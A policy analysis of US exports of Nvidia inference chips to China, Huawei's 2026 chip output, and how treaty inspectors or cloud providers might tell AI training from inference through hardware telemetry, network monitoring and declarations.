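Rhodium Group accepts that CUDA is much easier to use but doubts that this will keep users from switching for long. Chinese companies have seen the United States cut off supplies several times, so they will keep a second supplier even when sales resume. Huawei has reportedly been building software that translates CUDA programs for its own chips. It did something similar with phones, letting its operating system run Android apps until it had enough of its own. Rhodium Group also notes that the "sliding scale"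 gives Beijing an odd incentive to support Huawei, because doing so can get it better American chips.

Selling China chips only for inference would probably create less dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software than selling training chips would. A company serving a finished model has to move only one fairly stable piece of software to switch hardware, and DeepSeek has already published the code for doing this on Huawei's Ascend chips. A research team training new models changes its programs all the time and depends on CUDA much more.

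Supporters also hope to take customers from Huawei. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the American ban had been furthering Beijing's own goal, since Beijing would rather have its companies buy Chinese chips, even worse ones, to support its domestic industry.

That argument assumes that Huawei has chips it would otherwise sell. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its supply could not keep up with demand. A company that already sells everything it makes doesn't lose sales when a competitor arrives. IFP therefore expects American chips to add to China's total supply and do little to slow its chip industry. The research firm TrendForce, in a forecast for 2026 published by I-Connect007, expected strong demand for the H200 but still thought Chinese chips might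 rise to about half of the domestic market.

Nvidia could still undercut Huawei on price. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 950DT, its chip for generating text, probably costs about $20,000 and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory. Nvidia's H20 reads just as fast, and the 1.3 million on order in 2025 cost about $12,300 each. If there were enough of both chips, Huawei would have to cut its price or lose buyers, and either would leave it less money for its next chip.

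The last argument is that selling China older or weaker chips concedes little. ITIF stresses that the H200 uses a design Nvidia first released in 2022 and has since replaced. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes allowing the H200 while withholding Blackwell as an attempted compromise. The argument is stronger for the H20, since the 1.3 million on order in 2025 together equal only about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed.

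By memory bandwidth, however, the same H20s equal about 1.55 million H100s, so selling them adds far more capacity for inference than for training. A chip's age also matters less for inference. IFP estimates that the H200 is nearly as good as a Blackwell chip for many inference jobs, although Blackwell has up to a fivefold advantage in the jobs that suit it best. Somala suggests that a chip one generation old may give 60–70% of current inference performance, and that old chips stay useful for inference long after they are obsolete for training. The effects of a mistaken sale would therefore last for years.

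### The case against, with its numbers

Opponents of the H20 sales were the first to say that inference chips needed separate controls. The Institute for Progress warned that the 1.3 million H20s on order would more than double China's stock of roughly a million chips. It also said the order was more than six times the size of xAI's Colossus cluster. Comparing the number of chips is misleading for training but fairer for generating text. The institute wanted BIS to limit memory bandwidth or to restrict any data-centre chip with controlled high-bandwidth memory attached.

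Somala, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that Chinese developers get more out of each chip. DeepSeek's R1 cost users about 27 times less than o1. He calculates that if China had one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but used it 30 times as efficiently, it could run twice as much inference. This is the weakest part of his case, because the factor of 27 seems to come from the prices the two companies charged, which include a profit margin. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American developers can adopt them.

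He also describes many Chinese clusters as underused, because companies bought chips in 2023 and then gave up on building models. If so, more H20s would have been less valuable than he suggests. There is little sign of spare capacity now. A university purchase in October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026).

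Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which supports the H20 ban, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calling "the embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint. Liang thought Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to reach the same capabilities. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it has an interest in the ban. Liang's remarks were also about building models, so they are better evidence for restricting training chips than inference chips.

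Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a handful of chip companies would make modest gains while every other American technology company faced stronger Chinese competition. He expects American chips sold to China to free up Chinese chips for data centres in other countries. CNAS shares this concern and thinks American firms could permanently lose customers in those countries.

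CNAS and McGuire both tried in January 2026 to work out how many chips the new H200 rule would permit. The limit for each chip is half its American deliveries, a number Nvidia doesn't publish.

CNAS started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025. It assumed that two million were H200s, since that chip came out only in the second quarter of 2024. Using a count of AI supercomputers from early 2025, it estimated the American share at 85%, or 1.7 million H200s. Half of that is 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, for a total of nearly 900,000. CNAS thought the total would reach 2.3 million if the government also licensed H100s and the other chips that qualify.

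McGuire assumed that all two million H200s were sold to American customers, so his limit is a million. He calculated that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250%, compared with using only Chinese chips. That percentage applies to the computing power added that year, not to China's total. It implies that he expected Chinese makers to produce the equivalent of 400,000 H200s in 2026.

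CNAS used almost the same figure, 390,000. It averaged a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis with one from Bloomberg that was more than twice as high. The two think tanks' results therefore agree closely, but both depend on a figure for Chinese production that was very uncertain at the time.

### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI has since published a higher estimate. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in arithmetic speed to 880,000 H100s. An H200 counts as one H100 by this measure, so the 880,000 is directly comparable with the 400,000 and 390,000 above. The estimate leaves out China's several smaller chipmakers.

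Epoch AI worked out the number by tracing Huawei's supply of memory chips, which limits production more than anything else. SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer in China, could make far more processor dies than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity in the tens of millions of dies a year if it made nothing else.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Source of the memory |
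|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1,600 | cheaper, slower memory that Chinese factories can make in bulk |
| 910C | 430,000 | 3,200 | stockpiled Samsung chips and smuggled ones |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 4,000 | new Chinese production, and smuggled chips for about 80,000 |

Half of Huawei's output is the 950PR, the version for reading prompts. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the chip for that job because the company had so little fast memory. The 950PR reads memory at less than half the speed of an H20, so it is slow at generating text. Huawei keeps its scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which it planned to release only in the last quarter of the year. H20s would ease this shortage because they have fast memory, though little computing power.

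The next table compares several possible sales with Huawei's 2026 output, by arithmetic performance and by total memory bandwidth. The last column is calculated as if every 950DT reached 4,000 gigabytes a second. Most 950DTs have less memory than the full version and may not reach that speed, which would make the percentages in that column too low.

| Sale | Increase by arithmetic | Increase by memory bandwidth |
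|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million H20s, on order in 2025 | 22% | 135% |
| 1 million H200s, McGuire's estimate | 114% | 124% |
| 890,000 H200s, CNAS's estimate | 101% | 111% |
| 600,000 H200s, held in Hong Kong | 68% | 75% |
| 130,000 H200s, the most that Nvidia's revenue suggests | 15% | 16% |

With Epoch AI's figure, McGuire's 250% falls to 114%, so a million H200s would still more than double what Huawei adds in a year. The H20 row matters most for an inference-only policy. The sale in that row would add about a fifth to Huawei's output for training but more than double its output for generating text. Estimates in "H100 equivalents" don't show this difference because they measure only arithmetic.

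Nvidia earned at most $3.3 billion from these sales in the two quarters to 25 October, equivalent to about 130,000 chips at $25,000 each or about 80,000 at $40,000. Some of those chips may still be in Hong Kong. CNAS had estimated very accurately how many chips Washington would license (879,868 by May), but Nvidia's revenue accounts for at most about one in seven of them. Beijing's import policy explains most of the gap between licenses and sales. Neither think tank had claimed to predict deliveries, and CNAS had already described Chinese customs officials turning H200s away.

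These percentages all compare American chips with Chinese ones, but the quantities look small next to Nvidia's own production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so CNAS's 890,000 would be under 4% of one year's output. Together with everything Huawei makes, they would equal about 8% of it. CNAS concedes that the American lead will widen if American computing power keeps tripling every year and exports stay fixed, though it still expects some harm. McGuire worries more about applying the same formula to Nvidia's newer GB300, which could allow exports of 2.5 million of them in 2027 and raise the computing power China adds that year by over 1,000%.

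CFR has also argued, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, that Huawei can't close the gap on its own. In a scenario CFR considered very aggressive, Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025, so forecasters underestimated it by a lot. But even in CFR's scenario, Huawei's output fell from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

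Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes that this brings the training version forward by three quarters. By September Huawei had also installed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, large groups of chips wired to work as one machine, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). But Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its foreign memory by the end of 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

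### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also get American chips without a licence, which would make legal sales matter less. Nobody knows how many, but *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier CNAS report, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That middle estimate is about the most Nvidia can have sold legally to China in the two quarters to October 2026. Epoch AI doesn't try to count smuggled chips in its figures for China's Nvidia holdings.

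An H200 costs over $60,000 in China. The premium is indirect evidence that smuggling meets only part of the demand, since the price would be lower if smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese companies wanted. It also suggests that buyers would quickly put legal imports to use.

Renting has fewer obstacles, because the chips never enter China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import chips. There is no reliable public figure for how much they rent. Rented chips could make up a large share of what the biggest companies use, in which case sales of chips for use inside China would add less than the table's percentages suggest. In November 2026 BIS tightened restrictions on access to foreign data centres. If the new rule works, Chinese companies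 will need more chips at home, and each inference chip the United States sells them will be worth more.

Chips rented abroad aren't a perfect substitute for imported ones, either. A factory, hospital or government office in China may have to keep its data in the country, and the Chinese military is very unlikely to run its systems in a data centre in Malaysia. Companies can more easily do their research on chips abroad. Imported inference chips would therefore most help the industrial and military uses that Rhodium Group and CNAS worry about.

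### What evidence would tip the argument

The case for sales would be much stronger if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell. If its memory shortage eased and Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips while Ascends went unsold, each Nvidia sale would take revenue and users from Huawei, as supporters hope. The case would also be stronger if Chinese companies with a free choice kept writing their software for CUDA, or if extra inference capacity turned out to do little to speed up Chinese AI research because research agents spend most of their time waiting for training runs.

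As long as Huawei sells everything it makes and Nvidia has other customers for its production, opponents of freer sales have the stronger argument on both Huawei and revenue. Their argument on capability would become stronger if a Chinese developer with many inference chips and few training chips caught up with American developers, or if test-time compute kept improving results on work that no program can check. A reliable count of rented chips could help either side, but if the number were very large, the sales would matter less than both sides assume.

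The supporters' case may not get much stronger with time. Epoch AI expects memory to stop being Huawei's main constraint around 2028. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be working mostly with Huawei's hardware and software by then. If both are right, chip sales will start to take customers from Huawei only when China's leading developers no longer depend on Nvidia's software.

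## Can an inspector tell training from inference?

An inspector can usually tell training from inference if the measurements are trustworthy. In a 2026 experiment, software that read only a chip's power draw, memory use and similar figures correctly distinguished training from other work 98% of the time. But a chip that generates rollouts for reinforcement learning is running inference, and good software will label it that way. An inspector needs other evidence to find out whether those rollouts are then used to train a model, and the operator controls most of that evidence.

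### Signs outside the model

An inspector who could read a company's weights, data and code could easily recognise training. Few companies or governments would allow that, so most proposals rely on measurements that keep this content private. The measurements cover a chip's power draw, its memory use, the amount of data it exchanges with other chips, and how all of these change from second to second.

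Training adds a backward pass, which triples the arithmetic, so training on a passage uses more energy than reading it. Training also needs much more memory, about 1.1 trillion bytes for a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 70 to 140 billion to run it. In a large training run, the chips produce regular bursts of network traffic as they combine their updates, and their power draw often dips while they wait for each other.

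An inspector has to combine several measurements over time to infer what kind of job a chip is running, which researchers call workload classification. No single measurement is enough, because inference can look like training. A company with many users fills its spare memory with their conversations, so full memory doesn't show that a chip is training. Reading long prompts also keeps a chip's arithmetic units about as busy as training does. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 set-ups on an H100 that involved no training, and 101 of them looked like training when judged only by operations per byte.

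### The June 2026 experiment

When Ansari surveyed hardware monitoring in April 2026, classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to hide their training. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later.

Their software reads nine counters once a second. They cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data moving in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Nvidia's GPUs have reported these figures for years, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job. Another research group used Nvidia's detailed profiling tool instead, which makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

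The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 runs, 421 of which they disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and in the remaining 185 the chip was idle or doing other work, such as physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining or video rendering. The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows, summarised each window in 166 numbers, and tested the classifier on runs they had kept out of its training data.

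The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Cutting the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. It also worked on unfamiliar chips, scoring more than 99% on each of the nine GPU models when it had learned only from the other eight.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. Some disguises made the chip look less busy or kept its memory use low. Others imitated a different kind of job, mixed training with inference, or spread the work over several GPUs. To estimate how the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise, they left each of the 20 families out of its training data in turn and tested it on that family.

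| Disguised training | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Families the classifier had learned from | 100% |
| New families, average | 95.2% |
| New families, average including those built with knowledge of the classifier | 92.2% |
| New families that use several GPUs | at least 99.6% |
| New families built with knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% |

The lowest figures come from a round in which the evader could study the classifier, as if a company had stolen the inspector's software. Before the classifier was retrained, some of these jobs escaped detection up to 94% of the time. The hardest family of jobs to detect trained only a small set of extra weights and spread that training thinly among other work. If training takes up a tenth of each chip's time, the run needs ten times as many chips. That would make this a poor way to pretrain a large model, though it might work for modest fine-tuning.

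For a limit on large training runs, the result for several GPUs matters most, since nobody pretrains a large model on one chip. For that result, Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. They expect bigger runs to be at least as recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested in their work. They used only Nvidia chips, so the results may not apply to Huawei's. They also left out servers that answer many users at once, which is what most chips sold to China for inference would be doing. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty depends on this kind of detection, so a test by a sceptic would be useful.

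The figures also assume that the counter readings are genuine. Unlike a cloud customer, who controls only the programs it runs, the owner of a data centre controls everything between the chip and the inspector and could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a protected way to read the counters, a digital signature to stop anyone replacing the readings on the way to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring program had not been modified.

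Rahman has since begun a project that uses separate hardware sensors. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the project's funding page, explains that weaknesses in Nvidia's software or the operating system could let an evader insert false readings. Some evidence suggests that outside sensors would help. For 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari also measured power at the wall socket. With ordinary jobs, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported. With some of the disguises, the gap was 180 to 230 watts because hiding the training kept the main processor busy.

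### When training is rare

In the experiment, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged were training, but the other published rates imply that more than half of all the windows came from training. In a data centre that mostly serves users, that share would be much smaller, so at the same error rates a larger share of the flagged windows would be false alarms.

Suppose an inspector takes one window from each of 10,000 chips, and 1% of the chips are training. The classifier flags 99 of the 100 training chips. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or 303 chips, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips are training.

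Repeating the check helps a lot if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one window doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. The table shows the results if the inspector counts only the chips that the classifier flags every time.

| Windows in a row | Training chips flagged | Other chips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 2 | 98 | 9 | 91% |
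| 3 | 97 | 0.3 | 99.7% |

If real errors behaved like this, the problem would be gone after three windows, which take 90 seconds.

The classifier's errors probably repeat from one time window to the next. If an inference job looks like training because of its model or the length of its prompts, it will look like training in the next window too. In the worst case, the classifier flags the same 303 chips every time, so the inspector has as many false alarms after a month as after a minute. Chips that serve the same model behave alike, so the classifier could wrongly flag a whole cluster at once. Similarly, disguised training that fools the classifier once will probably keep fooling it.

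An inspector can at least ask the operator about errors that repeat. The 303 chips might belong to only four or five jobs, and the operator could explain each job once. A large pretraining run lasts for weeks, so there is time for questions. The inspector then has to decide whether to believe the answers, which is not a statistical problem.

The false-alarm rate of 3.06% could also be too low for a real inference data centre. The runs without training included mining, rendering and 34 recordings of idle chips, all of which are presumably easier to tell apart from training than a busy language model is. If all the false alarms came from inference, and the runs were about equally long, the rate for inference alone would be about 4.7%. An inspector could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but would then miss more training.

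### Rollouts are inference

Rahman and Tajdari's training runs cover supervised training, training spread over several GPUs, fine-tuning and the disguised versions. None of them uses reinforcement learning, and none of the inference runs generates rollouts. How their classifier would label either workload is therefore a guess, though a fairly safe one for some arrangements.

If the same chips generate the rollouts and then update the weights, an inspector should be able to detect the updates. In Alibaba's timings, described earlier, updates took 23% of a 366-second step, which is 84 seconds, or nearly three windows.

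Large developers often use separate chips to generate rollouts and to update the weights, though. In Alibaba's production training run of more than 3,000 chips, five chips generated rollouts for each one that updated the weights. A perfect classifier would label about 500 of every 3,000 chips as training and the other 2,500 as inference, so an inspector who counted only the training chips would miss five sixths of the chips used in the run. If the 500 were in another country, an inspector visiting the 2,500 would find only inference.

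Chips generating rollouts may show a recognisable pattern, with many going idle near the end of each training step. A classifier trained on enough examples might learn this pattern, but it would be much weaker in systems that accept rollouts from slightly older weights.

### Checking what an operator declares

Another approach is to make the operator declare what its chips are doing and then look for lies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, describe how this might work between rival states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Each operator would confidentially declare its large clusters and the models, data and code it runs on them. Inspectors would check that the declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing has been left out. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification a useful supplement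 but "too coarse-grained" to complete any of these checks.

They propose six kinds of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle distinguish training from inference on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | keep signed records of what each chip runs | researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
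| Network taps | sample the data passing between chips or servers | nobody has worked out how to verify a whole job from the samples |
| Power meters and other sensors | check that declared jobs account for all the computing | estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | let staff report violations safely | a violation may involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | look for inconsistencies | some people lie well |
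| National intelligence | find evidence without the operator's help | other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues say little about reinforcement learning, but several of their checks would apply to it.

The best sign that a server is generating rollouts is that its model keeps changing. A company serving the public can run the same model unchanged for weeks, while a rollout server must receive new weights at nearly every training step. In an earlier example, a server with eight H20s wrote 9,700 tokens a second, or roughly 40 kilobytes of text. If its model of 70 billion one-byte weights changed every 366 seconds, the server would have to receive an average of about 190 megabytes a second, nearly 5,000 times as much data as it writes. Encryption wouldn't hide this traffic, because an inspector only needs to know how much data arrived and when.

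Traffic between servers is easier to measure than traffic between chips. According to Baker and colleagues, the links between chips carry around a terabyte a second over proprietary hardware that would be very hard to tap, while connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and have more open designs. Recording all the traffic between servers would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so a tap would keep random samples. To detect weight updates, it could record only the total volume of traffic.

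There would be false alarms here too, because companies switch models as demand changes and sometimes release new versions. An operator hiding training could also send compressed weights or update less often, although that might slow the training. An inspector could require the operator to declare every new version. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps might be able to check that most of a cluster's memory contains particular data, such as a declared set of weights. If a supposedly finished model was different at every check, the operator would have to explain why.

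To check whether declared work really happened, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on re-running samples of it. An inspector picks some of the declared prompts at random, runs the declared model on them using trusted chips, and compares the results with the declared answers. If 1% of the declared answers were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Rounding differences between chips can change an answer, but Baker and colleagues think operators can control this for inference with little overhead.

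Something similar works for training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a protected processor recomputes some of the steps reported by an ordinary GPU and stops the run if the results differ by more than a set tolerance. Reinforcement learning is harder to check. One of the best defences against faked training records is to put the training data in a random order the operator can't choose, and Baker and colleagues note that this is impossible when the model generates the data during training.

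Reinforcement learning rollouts would easily pass the inference check. The declared model did write the text, so the inspector will get the same answers as long as the operator has kept the right version of the weights. The prompts might be more revealing, because reinforcement learning repeats the same problems many times. Baker and colleagues already want inspectors to look for too many near-duplicates, in case an operator is padding its declarations. But a customer who asks for a thousand attempts at one hard problem produces the same pattern, as would some of the most valuable legitimate uses of inference chips.

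Comparing a data centre's total computing with its declared jobs doesn't solve this either. Sensors can estimate the total, but only roughly, because a chip may use anything from under 1% to around 90% of its arithmetic capacity. Suppose inspectors had to allow a margin of 10% on 10,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, the unexplained tenth could do about 10^24 operations of training in a month, which is the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow in any one run. Rollouts wouldn't need the margin, because the operator could declare them as inference and the totals would still match.

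### Where the text goes

Generating text to train a different model is harder still to detect, because the weights of the model generating it don't change. DeepSeek's R1 helped write about 800,000 examples for training smaller models. To an inspector, it would have looked like any other model answering questions, since only the later use of its answers was different.

Answers are small and easy to move. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 answers come to about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A company might also answer customers' questions this year, keep the answers, and decide next year to train on them. Measurements taken this year could not detect that later decision.

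Records could help with services that have outside customers. If a company says it sold a billion answers, an inspector can compare that figure with the payments it received and the network traffic leaving the building. But companies also use a great deal of inference themselves, for research, programming and testing, and the only records of that use are their own. A research note, *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, describes early work towards monitoring instruments inside an inference system, which might eventually let outsiders find out how much autonomous research an organisation had used internally. So far the work has shown how one running model arranges its data in memory, and it is still far from showing what the model's answers are used for.

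An inspector may find it easier to start with the training run than with the chips that generated its text. Training on the text requires backward passes, which a classifier can detect. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the operator of a declared training run to trace a random sample of its data to the source. If a model wrote the text, the operator would hand over the program that generated it. The inspector could then trace the rollouts to the chips that produced them and count those chips too.

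This works only if inspectors know about the training run. It would suit a large run with thousands of chips updating a model, but not distillation, which can use too little computing to be monitored under the draft treaty. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

### A cloud provider and a state

How well an inspector can tell training from inference depends on who owns the machines. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that cloud companies could check on AI developers for governments, much as banks check for money laundering. A cloud company already knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent and for how long, and it has basic technical data on how the chips are used. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to work out whether a large job was training or inference and how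 much computing it used, without reading the customer's code. They listed evasion as an unsolved problem, but Rahman and Tajdari's later results suggest that it is manageable for ordinary training.

A cloud company is also well placed to catch rollouts. It owns the network, so it can see new weights arriving every few minutes and all the answers going back to one customer, whereas a public service would have traffic from thousands of users. The customer can't easily forge these traffic patterns.

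But the customer could generate rollouts with one company and update the weights with another, or in its own data centre in China, so each provider would know about only part of the work. This is why Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same rules. Providers also have a reason not to report big customers, because they may lose them.

Inspection is much harder when a state owns the data centres, or can give orders to the companies that do, because it can alter the software, the network and perhaps the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) examines what an inspector could learn when neither the GPU nor the computer around it can be trusted. The researchers set puzzles for the GPU and timed its answers. A chip that is secretly running something else takes longer to answer, and in their tests larger models caused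 longer delays.

In another test, the inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and at unpredictable moments requests a calculation that needs all of it. If the operator has moved the data to make room for another job, the answer comes more than a third of a second late. A model with 72 billion weights took up so much memory that the delay was obvious, but smaller models did not displace the data.

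These tests could help an inspector check that supposedly idle chips are idle, but they can't distinguish training from inference. Monfared and colleagues tried them only alongside inference and didn't measure how often the tests would be wrong. The memory test would also interfere with a chip that is allowed to serve users, since it takes up most of the memory those users need.

The other tools are not ready for use against a hostile state either. Ansari's April survey found that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, tamper-resistant counters inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of overseeing inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but the paper rated none as adequate against a highly capable state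 running the model itself.

A treaty could help by letting inspectors install their own equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine the designs, check the devices for hidden functions and analyse sensitive data on computers that neither side could tamper with. Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. A state that agreed to it would be acting more like the cooperative cloud company, so successful inspection depends mainly on what the state agrees to before the first chip arrives.

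Until then, the best evidence about rollouts may come from employees. An engineer who works on a model usually knows whether its answers are being used to train the next one. Hundreds of people can work on one model; OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors routinely meet many employees in private, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. It's unclear how well this would work in China, where the government could choose a small, loyal team and punish anyone who talked. Baker and colleagues also point out that there may be fewer people to ask as AI takes over more of the engineering.

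## What else could an agreement limit to hold training down?

Inspectors can't track whether a model's answers end up in someone else's training data, so an agreement may do better to limit things that are easier to measure, such as the traffic between chips, the amount of computing in one place and the total number of chips. These limits can hold down pretraining, but they restrict reinforcement learning (RL) less because chips that generate rollouts need little contact with one another. Limits strict enough to restrict RL would also restrict ordinary service to users. An agreement could also count the computing used to generate rollouts and synthetic text as training. Any fixed limit becomes less effective over time, because better methods let developers build the same model with less computing.

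### Slower links and smaller groups

An agreement could limit how fast each server sends and receives data. Suppose a company trains a model with 40 billion weights on 128 servers, each with eight H200s, and each training step covers 4 million tokens. The arithmetic for a step takes about 2.4 seconds. To combine their updates, each server also has to send and receive about 160 gigabytes, which takes 0.4 seconds on an ordinary data-centre network. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, the exchange would take 160 seconds and training would be nearly 70 times slower. The same limit wouldn't affect a server that answers users, because it sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second.

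Developers have found ways to train with much less traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the groups average their results. In the example, the 160-second exchange would then happen once every 20 minutes and add about 13% to the training time. Google DeepMind first tested DiLoCo on small models with a few groups. With 128 separate copies, the model would probably learn less from the same text. But Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train a 10-billion-weight model on computers on three continents.

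A limit of 10 megabytes a second would be much harder to evade. Each exchange would take more than four hours, so even with DiLoCo the training would take about 14 times as long. The limit would also slow RL, because a server running a 70-billion-weight model would need about two hours to receive a new version of the weights, whereas the average RL step in Alibaba's timings took six minutes. The developer could respond by training only a small adapter, or by sending only the weights that had changed most. Text services would work as before, but companies could no longer spread one model over several servers.

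The draft treaty would have inspectors enforce such a limit with slow cables. A limit built into the chip would require fewer inspections. Nvidia has built only mild versions, in the A800 and H800, and did not limit the ordinary network between servers. A stricter limit would also have to cover the chip's connection to the host computer, or the owner could send the updates through that connection.

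A RAND working paper by Kulp, Heim and colleagues describes a stricter design. The factory would assign each chip to a small fixed group, and the chips would exchange data at high speed only with others in their group. The design is not yet a product.

Memory would then limit what one group could train. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, and training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so a group could train a model of at most 70 billion weights, and in practice a smaller one. An owner could split a larger model between two groups, but the groups would have to send each other very roughly 200 megabytes a second. Capping the link between groups at 10 megabytes a second would prevent this, while a cap of 1 gigabyte a second would be too high. The speed of that link therefore matters more than the size of the group.

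Small groups would also make ordinary service worse. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 describes generating text with groups of 320 chips, which use each chip more fully than groups of eight would. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would not fit in a group of eight H200s unless DeepSeek stored each weight in about half a byte. For smaller models, a group could generate rollouts as well as it does now, provided it could still receive new weights.

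### Licences that run out and circuits that slow some jobs

The RAND paper also covers chips that stop working unless the owner regularly installs a new licence, which is a code signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A time-limited licence doesn't separate training from inference, but it gives the seller of a chip roughly the power that a cloud company has over a chip it rents out.

A licence for a set number of operations could partly separate training from inference, because training uses more of a chip's arithmetic capacity than generating text does. Suppose the licence lets each H200 perform 10% of the operations it could do in a month. The table shows how much of its capacity a chip would use without the licence, and how many more chips a company would need to do the same work under it. The table is based on 5% utilisation for generating text and 40% for training or reading prompts.

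| Job | Average use of arithmetic capacity | Chips needed under a 10% licence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 40% | 4 times as many |
| RL, with 73% of chip time spent generating | 14.5% | 1.45 times as many |
| Service that spends a quarter of its time reading prompts | 13.8% | 1.38 times as many |
| Service that almost only generates text | about 5% | no more |

The licence would hold back pretraining, but counting operations would barely distinguish RL from a service that reads long documents. If a regulator raised the allowance so that the service could run, RL could run too.

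Intel has sold server processors with features that stayed off until the buyer paid to activate them, so the technology for locking chip features exists. Counters that resist tampering by a state are still years away. China would also have to accept chips that an American code can stop, and its officials already suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia has argued that its chips should not contain kill switches.

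*Differential Architecture*, a paper at the 2026 computer architecture conference ISCA, proposes circuits that slow chosen workloads. Nvidia tried something like this in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum at half speed. Within weeks it mistakenly released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company with far fewer resources than a government, released software that restored full speed.

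Cryptocurrency mining is also easier to restrict than training, because it repeats one distinctive calculation. Training's backward pass mostly uses the same matrix multiplication as inference, so a circuit that slowed large multiplications would also make the chip process prompts more slowly. A designer might instead limit how often the owner can rewrite the memory that holds the weights. But that memory also holds data from users' conversations, which changes with every token, so the chip would need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

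### A limit on computing in one place

An agreement can also limit how many chips one customer can use together, without restricting the chips themselves. The United States now has a rule of this kind for rented chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. Megaspeed International in Singapore is one of the companies suspected of selling such remote access to Chinese customers, according to McQue (2026) in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

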